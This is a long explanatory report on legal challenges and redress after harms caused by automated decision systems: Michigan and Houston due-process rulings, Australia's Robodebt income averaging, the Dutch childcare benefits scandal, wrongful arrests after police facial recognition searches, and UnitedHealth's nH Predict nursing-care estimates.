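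The teachers lost their other main argument, that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. Courts let governments use imprecise methods, so a claimant generally has a better chance of proving that a procedure is unfair than that a model is bad. This supports the advice in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 43 disputes over AI systems and suggests that challengers appeal to procedural rights rather than treat the dispute as purely technical.

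### What a notice must contain, and what happens when nobody can explain the model

Judge Lawson's 2021 ruling would require an agency to tell people what they are accused of and the evidence for it. Under *K.W.*, a person whose benefits depend on a formula must also learn why the result changed, which in practice means seeing the data that went into it. The Houston ruling adds the requirement that people have a way to check the calculation. Khadija Cole would have learned from a notice that met all these requirements that the agency had averaged her quarterly wages, and she could have replied with her payslips.

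The Ninth Circuit's ruling binds the federal courts below it, but the decisions of trial judges like Lawson and Smith bind no other court. Smith only refused to end the case before trial, and the Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the Michigan forms were lawful.

In all these cases, somebody could have explained the result. Michigan's staff could read the logic trees, Idaho had its formula, and SAS knew how it calculated the scores. The courts had to deal with secrecy and bad drafting. With some machine-learned models, even the operators cannot say in ordinary terms why a particular person got a high score.

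Suppose an agency's model combines 200 facts about a claimant and gives her a fraud score of 0.83. An expert with access to the model and her data could reproduce the score and might find that one of the facts was wrong. This access could satisfy the Houston ruling, but it would not meet Judge Lawson's requirement, because the claimant still would not know what she is accused of doing.

An agency could avoid having to explain its model in its notices by using the score only to choose which files to investigate. Staff would then have to find evidence, such as a payslip from a week when the claimant said they were out of work, and the notice to the claimant could describe that evidence. This fits Michigan's ban on findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. It does not work where the score itself is the reason for the decision, as it was in Houston.

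An agency that relied on the score directly might argue under Mathews that an explanation would be expensive or impossible, and that the model makes fewer mistakes than staff do. When Judge Lawson found that better notice would cost little, he assumed that the agency knew its own reasons. The claimant could reply that Houston had to stop using secret scores for dismissals, and that an explanation nobody can produce is no more use to her than one a company withholds. None of these rulings settles the point, but her argument seems stronger when the penalty is four times the benefits, because a low average error rate gives her no way to show that the model was wrong about her.

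## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's welfare authorities reclaimed benefits through a scheme known as Robodebt, which used much the same arithmetic as Michigan's MiDAS but on a far larger scale. Between July 2015 and November 2019, they unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest compensation. The scheme applied fixed rules and used no machine learning.

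### How averaging created debts

People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. Employers, however, reported earnings to the tax office for a whole year or another period of employment. Robodebt divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with the person's reports.

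In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, a total of A$26,000, and then loses her job. From January to June she receives A$550 a fortnight in benefits and truthfully reports no earnings. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. If her employer recorded her as employed for the whole financial year, the computer spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. She would qualify for only A$100 a fortnight on that income, so she appears to have been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received benefits. This creates an apparent debt of A$5,850, which a 10% penalty raises to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. On the averaged income, she would also have qualified for a small benefit while she was working, but she did not claim it, so nothing offsets the debt.

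Students were particularly exposed, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide, as Austaxpolicy points out.

For years before Robodebt, officials treated differences between tax and benefit records only as leads. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff time as possible. People had to explain the discrepancy themselves or the computer would raise a debt. This account comes from the report of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's report.

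The woman in the example could clear herself if she still had her payslips. Robodebt went back about five years, but the Department of Human Services, which ran it, had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and it sent many letters to old addresses. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department.

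Replying could also make things worse. The first letter asked people to confirm their annual earnings, and many did because the figure was correct. Nobody warned them that the computer would then average it. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### Legal advice before and during the scheme

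Human Services had evidence in 2014 that the method was inaccurate. When it compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure may include small differences, and it does not show how many people owed nothing.

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, also objected. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 ministers were briefed that the plan would need a change in the law. By March the version prepared for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that the plan needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income. Cabinet approved the plan.

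Complaints were widely reported in December 2016, and the Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry. Social Services obtained new in-house advice that officials could use averaging "as a last resort" when someone supplied no information. The advice cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked about earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the objections in it. The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules matched the legislation, and ministers relied on that report to answer critics for the next two years.

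In August 2018, a law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that the department could not determine someone's benefit by averaging their income. The department paid for the advice but never acted on it or asked for a final version.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled Social Services staff preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared four others of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Commission did not refer the two officials to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial.

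### What happened when people won their appeals

People who disputed a Robodebt could take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the case afresh. First-tier hearings were private, the department did not normally attend them, and the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions.

One of the members, law professor Terry Carney, put specific legal questions to the department in a case he decided in March 2017 and invited it to the hearing. It sent written submissions that left two of the questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

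Many of his colleagues reached similar conclusions. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier decisions from 2016 to 2022 that questioned averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Appellants therefore won the argument about four times in five, but there was only about one favourable decision for every 1,000 people who received an unlawful demand.

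Human Services carried out the tribunal's orders for the people who had appealed, and kept averaging everyone else's income. First-tier rulings do not bind officials in other cases, although the law required the head of Social Services to have "due regard" to them. If the department thought the rulings were wrong, it could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which usually published its decisions, but it did not see an appeal through to a decision in any of these cases. It also did not tell tribunal members in later cases what their colleagues had decided, so each new appellant had to make the argument from scratch.

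Most of the victims probably received their debts after the department had Carney's reasoned ruling that the method was unlawful. The online system had raised averaged debts against about 99,000 people by late January 2017, six weeks before the ruling, not counting people whose cases staff had handled manually in the pilots. The final total was about 433,000. When Justice Murphy approved the first class-action settlement in 2021, he wrote that the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the tribunal or appealing to a court. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the passage.

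### How officials explained it

Officials gave the Royal Commission several reasons for carrying on. One was that tribunal members disagreed, so the department could choose which view to follow. The 114 decisions accepting averaging lend this some support. But some of those appellants may have had steady earnings, for which averaging gives roughly the right answer, and the members who decided their cases may not have known about the contrary rulings. If the disagreement was real, the obvious way for the department to settle it was to appeal.

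Officials also described averaged income as the best evidence available when a person had supplied nothing better. In 2018, the department's new head, Renée Leon, asked whether Carney's criticisms meant the department had made a mistake, and its chief lawyer gave her a version of this argument. Holmes rejected the argument because the best available evidence still has to be capable of supporting the decision. An annual total cannot show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, even if that person has had many chances to reply. The department could also have asked employers, as it used to.

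Another explanation was that appealing would have put vulnerable people through a second hearing. Holmes thought one was "entitled to be cynical" about this. In May 2018, a departmental lawyer had advised against a challenge for a different reason, that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole approach.

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted never having read one of the main decisions. She conceded that the department had worked from a "flawed assumption", according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). The inquiry also saw an email in which one of her colleagues warned that leaving a "zero-debt" decision unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box", so at least some officials understood that a ruling about one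 person's debt had implications for everyone else's.

Ignorance and concealment probably both played a part. The departments had no system for passing important rulings up to senior staff, and because the rulings were private, ignoring them carried little risk.

### Masterton, Amato and the end of averaging

Two women instead went to the Federal Court, whose judgments are public. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019. Human Services recalculated her debt within days and later reduced it to zero, hoping this would end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. Pi and colleagues list "strategic concession" among the ways institutions respond to challenges to AI. This is a clear example from a simpler system, because the individual gets what she asked for while the rule that harmed her stays in place.

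However, the case made government lawyers look at the question properly. In March 2019 they advised that averaging could not establish Masterton's debt, and recommended asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser. Human Services took five months to send the request. In September, the Solicitor-General answered that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income.

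Deanna Amato brought a second case in June 2019. The government settled it that November and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. On 19 November, shortly before the settlement became final, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based on income averaging alone.

In May 2020 the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to refund what people had paid. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million and the cancelled debts at A$1.751 billion, slightly less than the court's later figures. This correction, which the tribunal's rulings had called for three years earlier, also covered people who had never appealed.

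Parliament has since replaced the tribunal with one that must publish important rulings and report recurring errors. It opened in October 2024. That same month Social Services announced that it would follow its own reading of the law, rather than an August 2024 tribunal ruling, when it reviewed debts affected by another way of spreading earnings across fortnights. The department made this disagreement public, which it had not done under Robodebt. The Ombudsman promised to examine the issue separately.

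### The two class settlements

Refunds returned the money but did not compensate people for what had happened in the meantime. A class action began on the day the government abandoned averaging. The government settled it a year later, on the day the trial was due to start, for about A$112 million. Only the 381,000 people who had paid something received a share, and an equal split would have given them less than A$300 each.

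The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which means that officials knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and harmed people. In September 2024 two members of the class asked to appeal against the old settlement. The government agreed to a new one in 2025, and the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. It provides up to A$475 million in compensation on top of the original A$112 million, plus legal and administrative costs. In her statement as attorney-general, *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland called it the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

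About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They fall into several groups:

- People who repaid debts based wholly on averaging can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing any evidence of loss. So can those who repaid more than they turned out to owe.
- People who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had repaid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand caused them some loss.
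- Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead. It covers financial losses, up to A$20,000 for other harm that followed from them or from physical injury, up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, and aggravated damages with no limit.
- People who were close to someone whose death a Robodebt contributed to can claim if they developed a psychiatric illness as a result. They must have an individual assessment.

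People who answered the first letter with pay details receive nothing if the department used those details to calculate the debt. The law allowed such debts, and many of these people may have owed the money. But they faced the same unreasonable demand for old records as everyone else.

Beach expects the administrators to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after averaging stopped. The government will also pay up to A$60 million for administration, about 13 cents for every dollar of compensation. The New Daily puts Robodebt's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Ministers had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion.

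### How Dutch parents came to owe whole years of childcare benefit

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and later checks what they were entitled to. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to investigate. The model scored applications for the risk of errors, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones without being able to see what had produced the score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the country's data protection authority later found that using this factor was discriminatory. Investigators also selected some families without the model, pursuing whole groups because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

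A high score should only have led somebody to look at the file, but the recovery rules made a high score much more dangerous. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the benefit for the entire year. In a hypothetical case, a parent receives €10,000 towards a bill of €11,000 and can prove that she paid only €500 of the remaining €1,000. A proportionate correction would reclaim about €455, but under the all-or-nothing rule she would owe the full €10,000. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable payment plan.

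The model influenced who faced an investigation, and the rules turned small gaps in the paperwork into ruinous debts. Officials using a more accurate model would still have found parents who had made minor mistakes and reclaimed the full amount from them.

Appeals also gave Dutch parents little protection, but for a different reason. Australian tribunal members mostly recognised what was wrong with Robodebt, whereas the Dutch Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

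### Compensating the Dutch parents

The Dutch government promised every victim at least €30,000 and set up a separate organisation to handle claims. About 69,600 parents applied before the deadline at the end of 2023. Staff first quickly check whether a parent appears to be a victim, then do a full assessment, which can raise the payment. They had finished nearly all the full assessments by the end of December 2025, about five years after the promise.

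About 60% of the recognised victims received €30,000 and the others received more, and the average was about €40,400. These payments came to just over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which implies a little over 40,000 recognised victims. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole recovery operation, which also covers further damages and practical support for families, but it may not spend all of it.

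Parents whose losses exceeded these payments can claim more, and most of the remaining delay is in these claims. In one route, run by the foundation Gelijkwaardig Herstel (2026), a volunteer first helps the parent write an account of what happened. Others then calculate the loss, and the parent decides what to do with the result. On 31 July 2026 the foundation had about 6,200 parents registered. Roughly 2,000 were still working on their accounts, 794 had reached the calculation, and 289 were at the last step.

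The government also offers flat-rate routes, which require less proof. Parents have to show that a harmful event plausibly occurred, sometimes with documents and sometimes with only an explanation. However, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, officials do not presume further damage if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year over only one or two years, or if the authority quickly reversed the demand. These parents need additional evidence for their claims.

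In January 2025 an advisory committee recommended ways to speed up the assessment of further damages, and the government has been implementing them. It aims to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027. In July 2026 the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) described the operation as moving towards completion, but also addressed questions about newspaper reports that some parents may have been overpaid.

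### Why repair takes so long

The Australian refund was the fastest redress in either country. The government's records showed whose debts involved income averaging and how much they had paid, so it could return the money without asking anyone to prove a loss. The records did not show who had lost a home or become ill because of a debt. To establish that, someone has to reconstruct events from up to a decade ago and separate the effects of the debt from those of the person's other problems. The victims with the most serious losses now have to produce old documents, even though they got into trouble under Robodebt because they could not do so.

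Fixed payments avoid much of this work, but neither country has found an amount that is both quick to pay and adequate for the people worst affected. Australia's A$1,750 is low enough to pay without evidence but far too low for someone with serious losses, who must take the slower route. The Dutch minimum of €30,000 covers much more, and 60% of victims received no more than that after their full assessment. But a sum that large exposes the government to complaints about overpayment and gives it a reason to check each applicant carefully, which takes time.

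Stopping the scheme in March 2017, when Carney identified the fault in a ruling, would have been much cheaper for Australia. The later victims would not have been given debts, and they would now have no losses to prove.

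## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition and false gun alerts

Police in the United States use facial recognition software to identify people in photographs. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, the software relies on machine learning. It produces leads that somebody has to check. If the police skip the check, they can jail the wrong person long before a court hears the case.

### How a police face search works

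An investigator starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. The software converts the face into a numerical template, scores its similarity to each template in a database and returns a ranked list of candidates. An analyst may choose one and send the name to a detective, who can put the person's photograph in a line-up or apply for an arrest warrant. Robert Dillon's lawyers describe this process in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of his lawsuit over an arrest in Florida.

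The candidate list from a facial recognition search may contain hundreds of faces, and at most one belongs to the person the police want. If that person has no photograph in the database, every candidate is wrong. Florida's main police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If the software mistook only one stranger in a million for the person in the probe image, a search of the whole database would still produce about 38 false candidates.

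The similarity score is also easy to misread as a probability. A score of 93% measures how alike two templates are, not the chance that they show the same person.

### Why a line-up cannot confirm a match

After a match, detectives often show a witness six photographs, one of the candidate and five of "fillers", people known to be innocent. The software picked the candidate because he looks like the culprit, but the police usually choose fillers who look like the candidate. An innocent candidate will therefore probably look more like the culprit than any of the fillers, and even a witness with a fairly good memory may choose him.

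An example with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose a suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the line-up, and the witness would pick him 80% of the time if he were guilty. Suppose also that the police found him through a tip unrelated to his appearance, and the witness would pick him one time in six if he were innocent. Being picked would then raise the probability of his guilt from 50% to about 83%. But if the software found him, and his resemblance to the culprit meant the witness would pick him 60% of the time even if he were innocent, being picked would raise the probability only to about 57%.

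Evidence that does not depend on a suspect's face, such as phone location data or bank records, would be a much better test of whether police have the right person. The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

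In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. A facial recognition search using surveillance video of the theft had produced his photograph. According to BridgeDetroit, the shop employee who then picked him from six photographs had not been there during the theft and was going by the same video.

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. It agreed to pay him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports, and to change its procedures. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) lets the court enforce the agreement for four years. The main rules are:

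- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match alone or a match plus a line-up. They need further independent evidence.
- Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that independent evidence already points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer showing the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve each lead. Their report must describe any faults in the probe image, and detectives must attach it to a warrant request.
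- Officers must complete training before they can request a search.

Detroit also had to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a face search led to an arrest or a warrant. If the auditors found no independent evidence, the police had to notify the prosecutor. Like Michigan's review of its fraud findings, the audit covered people who had never complained, but the agreement did not require the police to tell them directly. In spring 2026 the department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately supply the findings, so the public could not tell whether there were more cases like Williams's.

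The department ran nine face searches in 2025, down from 28 in 2024 and roughly 100 in 2023. It attributes the decline to the new rules. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead.

### Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The manager knew him as a regular customer. A police officer photographed a computer screen showing the surveillance footage, and the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a face search, apparently using those photos. The search returned a "93% match" to Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers.

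The investigating officer phoned Dillon on 15 December. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. In January 2024 the manager picked him from six photographs and wrote that she was completely sure. Two days later, a search of licence plate cameras found no trace of his vehicles in the county around the date of the crime.

The file then shows no activity until the end of July, when the officer applied for a warrant. He cited the match and the line-up but, according to Dillon's lawyers, left out the phone call, the licence plate search and the fact that the suspect was a regular. A deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024, and he spent the night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charge on 24 October.

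The police could have cleared him months earlier by looking for his scar in the footage or checking his phone's location. They might also have found the real culprit, who appeared to have ordered food online and so may have left a name or payment record. The culprit was a regular customer, so older footage might have shown him more clearly.

Dillon had a chance to reply eight months before his arrest, which is unusual in a criminal case. But only the officer who suspected him heard his answer. *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires an impartial official to decide whether someone loses welfare payments. In Dillon's case, the impartial official was the judge who signed the warrant, and she saw only what the officer chose to include.

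Each agency has since said that someone else is responsible. Jacksonville Beach police say the decision to seek a warrant lay with the prosecutor's office. The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the state's face database, told ABC News that search results are "never 'matches'" and that only an officer who treats them as proof is liable (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026).

Dillon sued on 10 June 2026, seeking damages and changes in police policy. He amended the complaint in July and dropped the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant. The remaining defendants are the city, the investigating officer, the Jacksonville sheriff and one of the sheriff's sergeants. Most of this account comes from Dillon's complaint, and its claims have not been tested at trial.

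### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used fake identity cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. According to Fox News' *Grandmother sues after alleged AI facial recognition error* (2026), West Fargo police used Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, to search for the face on one of the cards. The search led to a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police gave her name to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photographs.

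MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports that the chief later pointed out that a person using a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. If the fraudster used a picture of Lipps, the software identified the face correctly and the detectives drew the wrong conclusion, a mistake that more accurate software would not prevent.

Police arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without anyone interviewing her. Part of that time was connected with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She was then taken to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond.

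Prosecutors dropped the charges and she went free on 24 December, after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. The police could have sought those records and compared her with the woman in the surveillance footage before arresting her. According to her complaint, that woman had a different build, facial features and tattoos. West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody because they thought the evidence was too weak.

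Fargo police initially said they had used the right safeguards. In March 2026 the chief admitted mistakes and apologised for the damage to public trust, but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Three months after her release, her lawyers were still waiting for the police to clear her of suspicion.

She sued the city of Fargo and a detective on 15 September 2026 for $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

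### The cancelled gun alert in Maryland

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift home from football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. Software monitoring the school's cameras mistook his bag of Doritos for a gun, with 90% confidence. Few pupils carry guns, so most such alerts may be false, and somebody needs to check each one.

School safety staff and a police representative correctly decided that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert. But more than ten minutes later, the principal forwarded an image from the alert to the police officer stationed at the school, as International Business Times' *AI Flagged Doritos Bag As Gun With 90% Confidence* (2026) reports. That officer called for help. Police arrived with guns drawn, detained Allen and other students, and handcuffed Allen, according to Public Justice (2025).

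The officers had received the image but not the decision to cancel the alert. A system might have prevented the confrontation by marking every copy of the image as cancelled, or by making staff confirm an alert's status before calling the police. Four students sued the school district, police officers and the software company on 17 November 2026.

### Why redress comes only after the arrest

Police usually cannot warn suspects before arresting them, because a guilty suspect might flee or destroy evidence. The main safeguard is therefore a judge's review of the warrant application, which the suspect has no chance to correct.

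Suspects may not learn of the face search even after they are arrested, which leaves them unable to ask who else the software listed as a possible match. Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 drug sale in 2015. He learned of the search and argued that the software had picked the wrong man, but he could not get enough information about the search to challenge it properly.

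Some innocent defendants may also plead guilty. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told the Associated Press that people facing both a facial recognition match and a line-up identification often come under heavy pressure to do so, especially if they have a criminal record (Insurance Journal, 2024). Innocent people who plead guilty are unlikely to appear in the ACLU's count of 15 wrongful arrests, so the true number is probably higher.

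People who sue may not get damages. Officers can claim qualified immunity, as the Michigan benefits officials did. An officer who obtained a warrant has further protection, because a judge approved the arrest. A plaintiff can overcome that protection by showing that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge. Dillon's lawyers therefore list seven omissions and misstatements in the warrant application.

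A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is not liable merely because it employed the officer. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, or its deliberate indifference to an obvious need such as training, caused the violation. Under Jacksonville Beach's policy, officers were to make their own "identity determination" and not rely solely on the software. Dillon's lawyers argue that this encouraged the mistake, because an officer could think a line-up was enough. The city could reply that the officer failed to follow a sound policy.

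Even after prosecutors drop a charge, the arrest remains on record. Dillon needed nearly a year, and the ACLU's help, to have his expunged. The county took his mugshot off its website only after a television reporter intervened, and copies stayed on other sites. His lawyers believe his photographs are still in the face database and that he cannot remove them, so he could come up again whenever police search for someone who looks like him.

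### The police case and the evidence on accuracy

Detroit's police say the software provides useful leads in violent crimes. Michigan's state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Without the software, detectives would have to find suspects some other way, perhaps by circulating a picture, and people who see a picture can also mistake one stranger for another. In Dillon's and Lipps's cases, ordinary detective work could have exposed the error.

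These are good arguments for using a match as a lead, but there is little evidence of how much the leads help. About 60% of Detroit's 115 search requests in 2020 produced a possible match, though not necessarily the right person. The department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. Without such figures, nobody can say whether 15 known wrongful arrests is many or few for the amount of use.

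Accuracy also depends heavily on the photographs. Mugshots and driving licence pictures usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, while probe images are often dark, blurred or taken from an angle. Good results with clear pictures are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of a search like the one that identified Dillon. Professional examiners also make mistakes, and Dillon's lawyers cite an average error rate of about 30% in simulated face searches, though that figure may not hold for real cases. According to the ACLU's summary of the Detroit settlement (ACLU, 2024), the technology also misidentifies people of colour more often. All nine of Detroit's searches in 2025 were for Black males.

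Telling officers that a match is only a lead has not stopped wrongful arrests. In most of the known cases, police had received such a warning and arrested an innocent person anyway, according to the ACLU of Maryland. Since 2019, Detroit's policy had barred arrests based solely on a match, but in February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a wrong match and a photo line-up. A line-up lets police say they had more than the match, so the 2024 ban on relying on the two together is much more useful than the older warning.

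The Fargo Police Department's new policy, *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), says a supervisor must check that independent evidence supports the match before a case goes to prosecutors. Officers should submit every probe image from an incident and may no longer use searches by other local forces. These two rules address the mistakes in Lipps's case, but the policy does not mention line-ups.

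### What the defence learns about the search

At least 15 states restrict or regulate police facial recognition searches, according to BridgeDetroit, and Vermont has banned them. New Jersey requires the authorities to notify defendants when investigators have used such a search. Indiana, like Detroit, forbids arrests based only on a match and a photo line-up, but that rule does not by itself require anyone to tell a defendant that a search took place.

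Detroit police must give prosecutors the search report whenever a case involving a face search leads to charges. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that defence lawyers must also be told when facial recognition was part of the evidence. Fargo's policy requires officers to record each search and the number of leads it produced, but does not specifically require anyone to tell the defendant.

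Defendants need to know more than that police ran a search. The probe image, which is the photo police searched with, would let them point out a mismatch such as a missing scar. The full candidate list might show that somebody else scored almost as highly as they did. Detroit's report form includes the probe image and the number of images the search returned, but has no space for the other candidates' names or scores.

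## Care denied by Medicare Advantage insurers

The insurer UnitedHealth uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long an older patient will need nursing care after leaving hospital. The company says the estimate helps staff plan, and that a doctor decides whether to stop paying. Patients and bereaved families are suing the company, alleging that it stops paying close to the predicted date, whatever the patient's own doctor advises.

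Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. Members can choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private company provides the coverage, largely at public expense. About 33 million people had one in 2024. The plan must pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility while the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation and can in practice get it only there. Somebody has to judge when that need ends, and an earlier end date saves the insurer money. A patient is misclassified if the insurer considers them ready to leave when they still need the care.

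Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. A doctor ordered intensive physical therapy in June, but around 20 July UnitedHealth's insurance arm stopped paying for his nursing facility because it thought he could safely leave. His family lost several appeals and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) takes this account from the original complaint. It also describes Dale Tetzloff, who had a stroke at 74 and was supposed to receive at least 100 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 20 days, resumed when his wife won an appeal, and stopped again after 40 days. His care cost more than $70,000 over ten months.

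### What the plaintiffs allege about nH Predict

According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict estimates a patient's length of stay and discharge date by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million. The plaintiffs call it AI, while UnitedHealth calls it a "data-driven care support tool". It is unclear from either description whether it uses machine learning.

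An estimate like this can be accurate on average but wrong about an individual. If similar patients stayed 20 days on average, some stayed much longer because they recovered slowly. Some past stays may also have ended because an insurer stopped paying, so the data may partly reflect what insurers would pay for and not only what patients needed.

The more serious allegation, for which the plaintiffs cite the news site STAT, is that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the predictions. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have had almost no discretion, since 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is just under five hours. If it applied to an average, they could have let one patient stay longer as long as others left early. The plaintiffs also allege that employees refused to show the software's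 reports to patients and doctors because the information was proprietary.

### UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth denies these allegations. It gives its fullest account of the software in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the memorandum, the company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is still necessary, one of about 122 doctors applies Medicare's criteria to the patient's records, without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth renamed the subsidiary Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

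On this account, the estimate gives staff time to arrange home care or order safety equipment before the patient leaves. Coordinators also use it to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility.

The review dates could affect when patients lose coverage even if no doctor sees the prediction. Suppose the software predicts 14 days for a patient who will need 25. A coordinator who relies on it may schedule a review for day 13, and a doctor could then end coverage by mistake. That mistake could not happen if the review were on day 25. Coordinators can choose other dates, and Medicare also requires periodic assessments, so the size of this effect depends on how closely coordinators follow the software.

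A Senate investigation found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the software nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The company adopted both together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the software alone. The increase also does not show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

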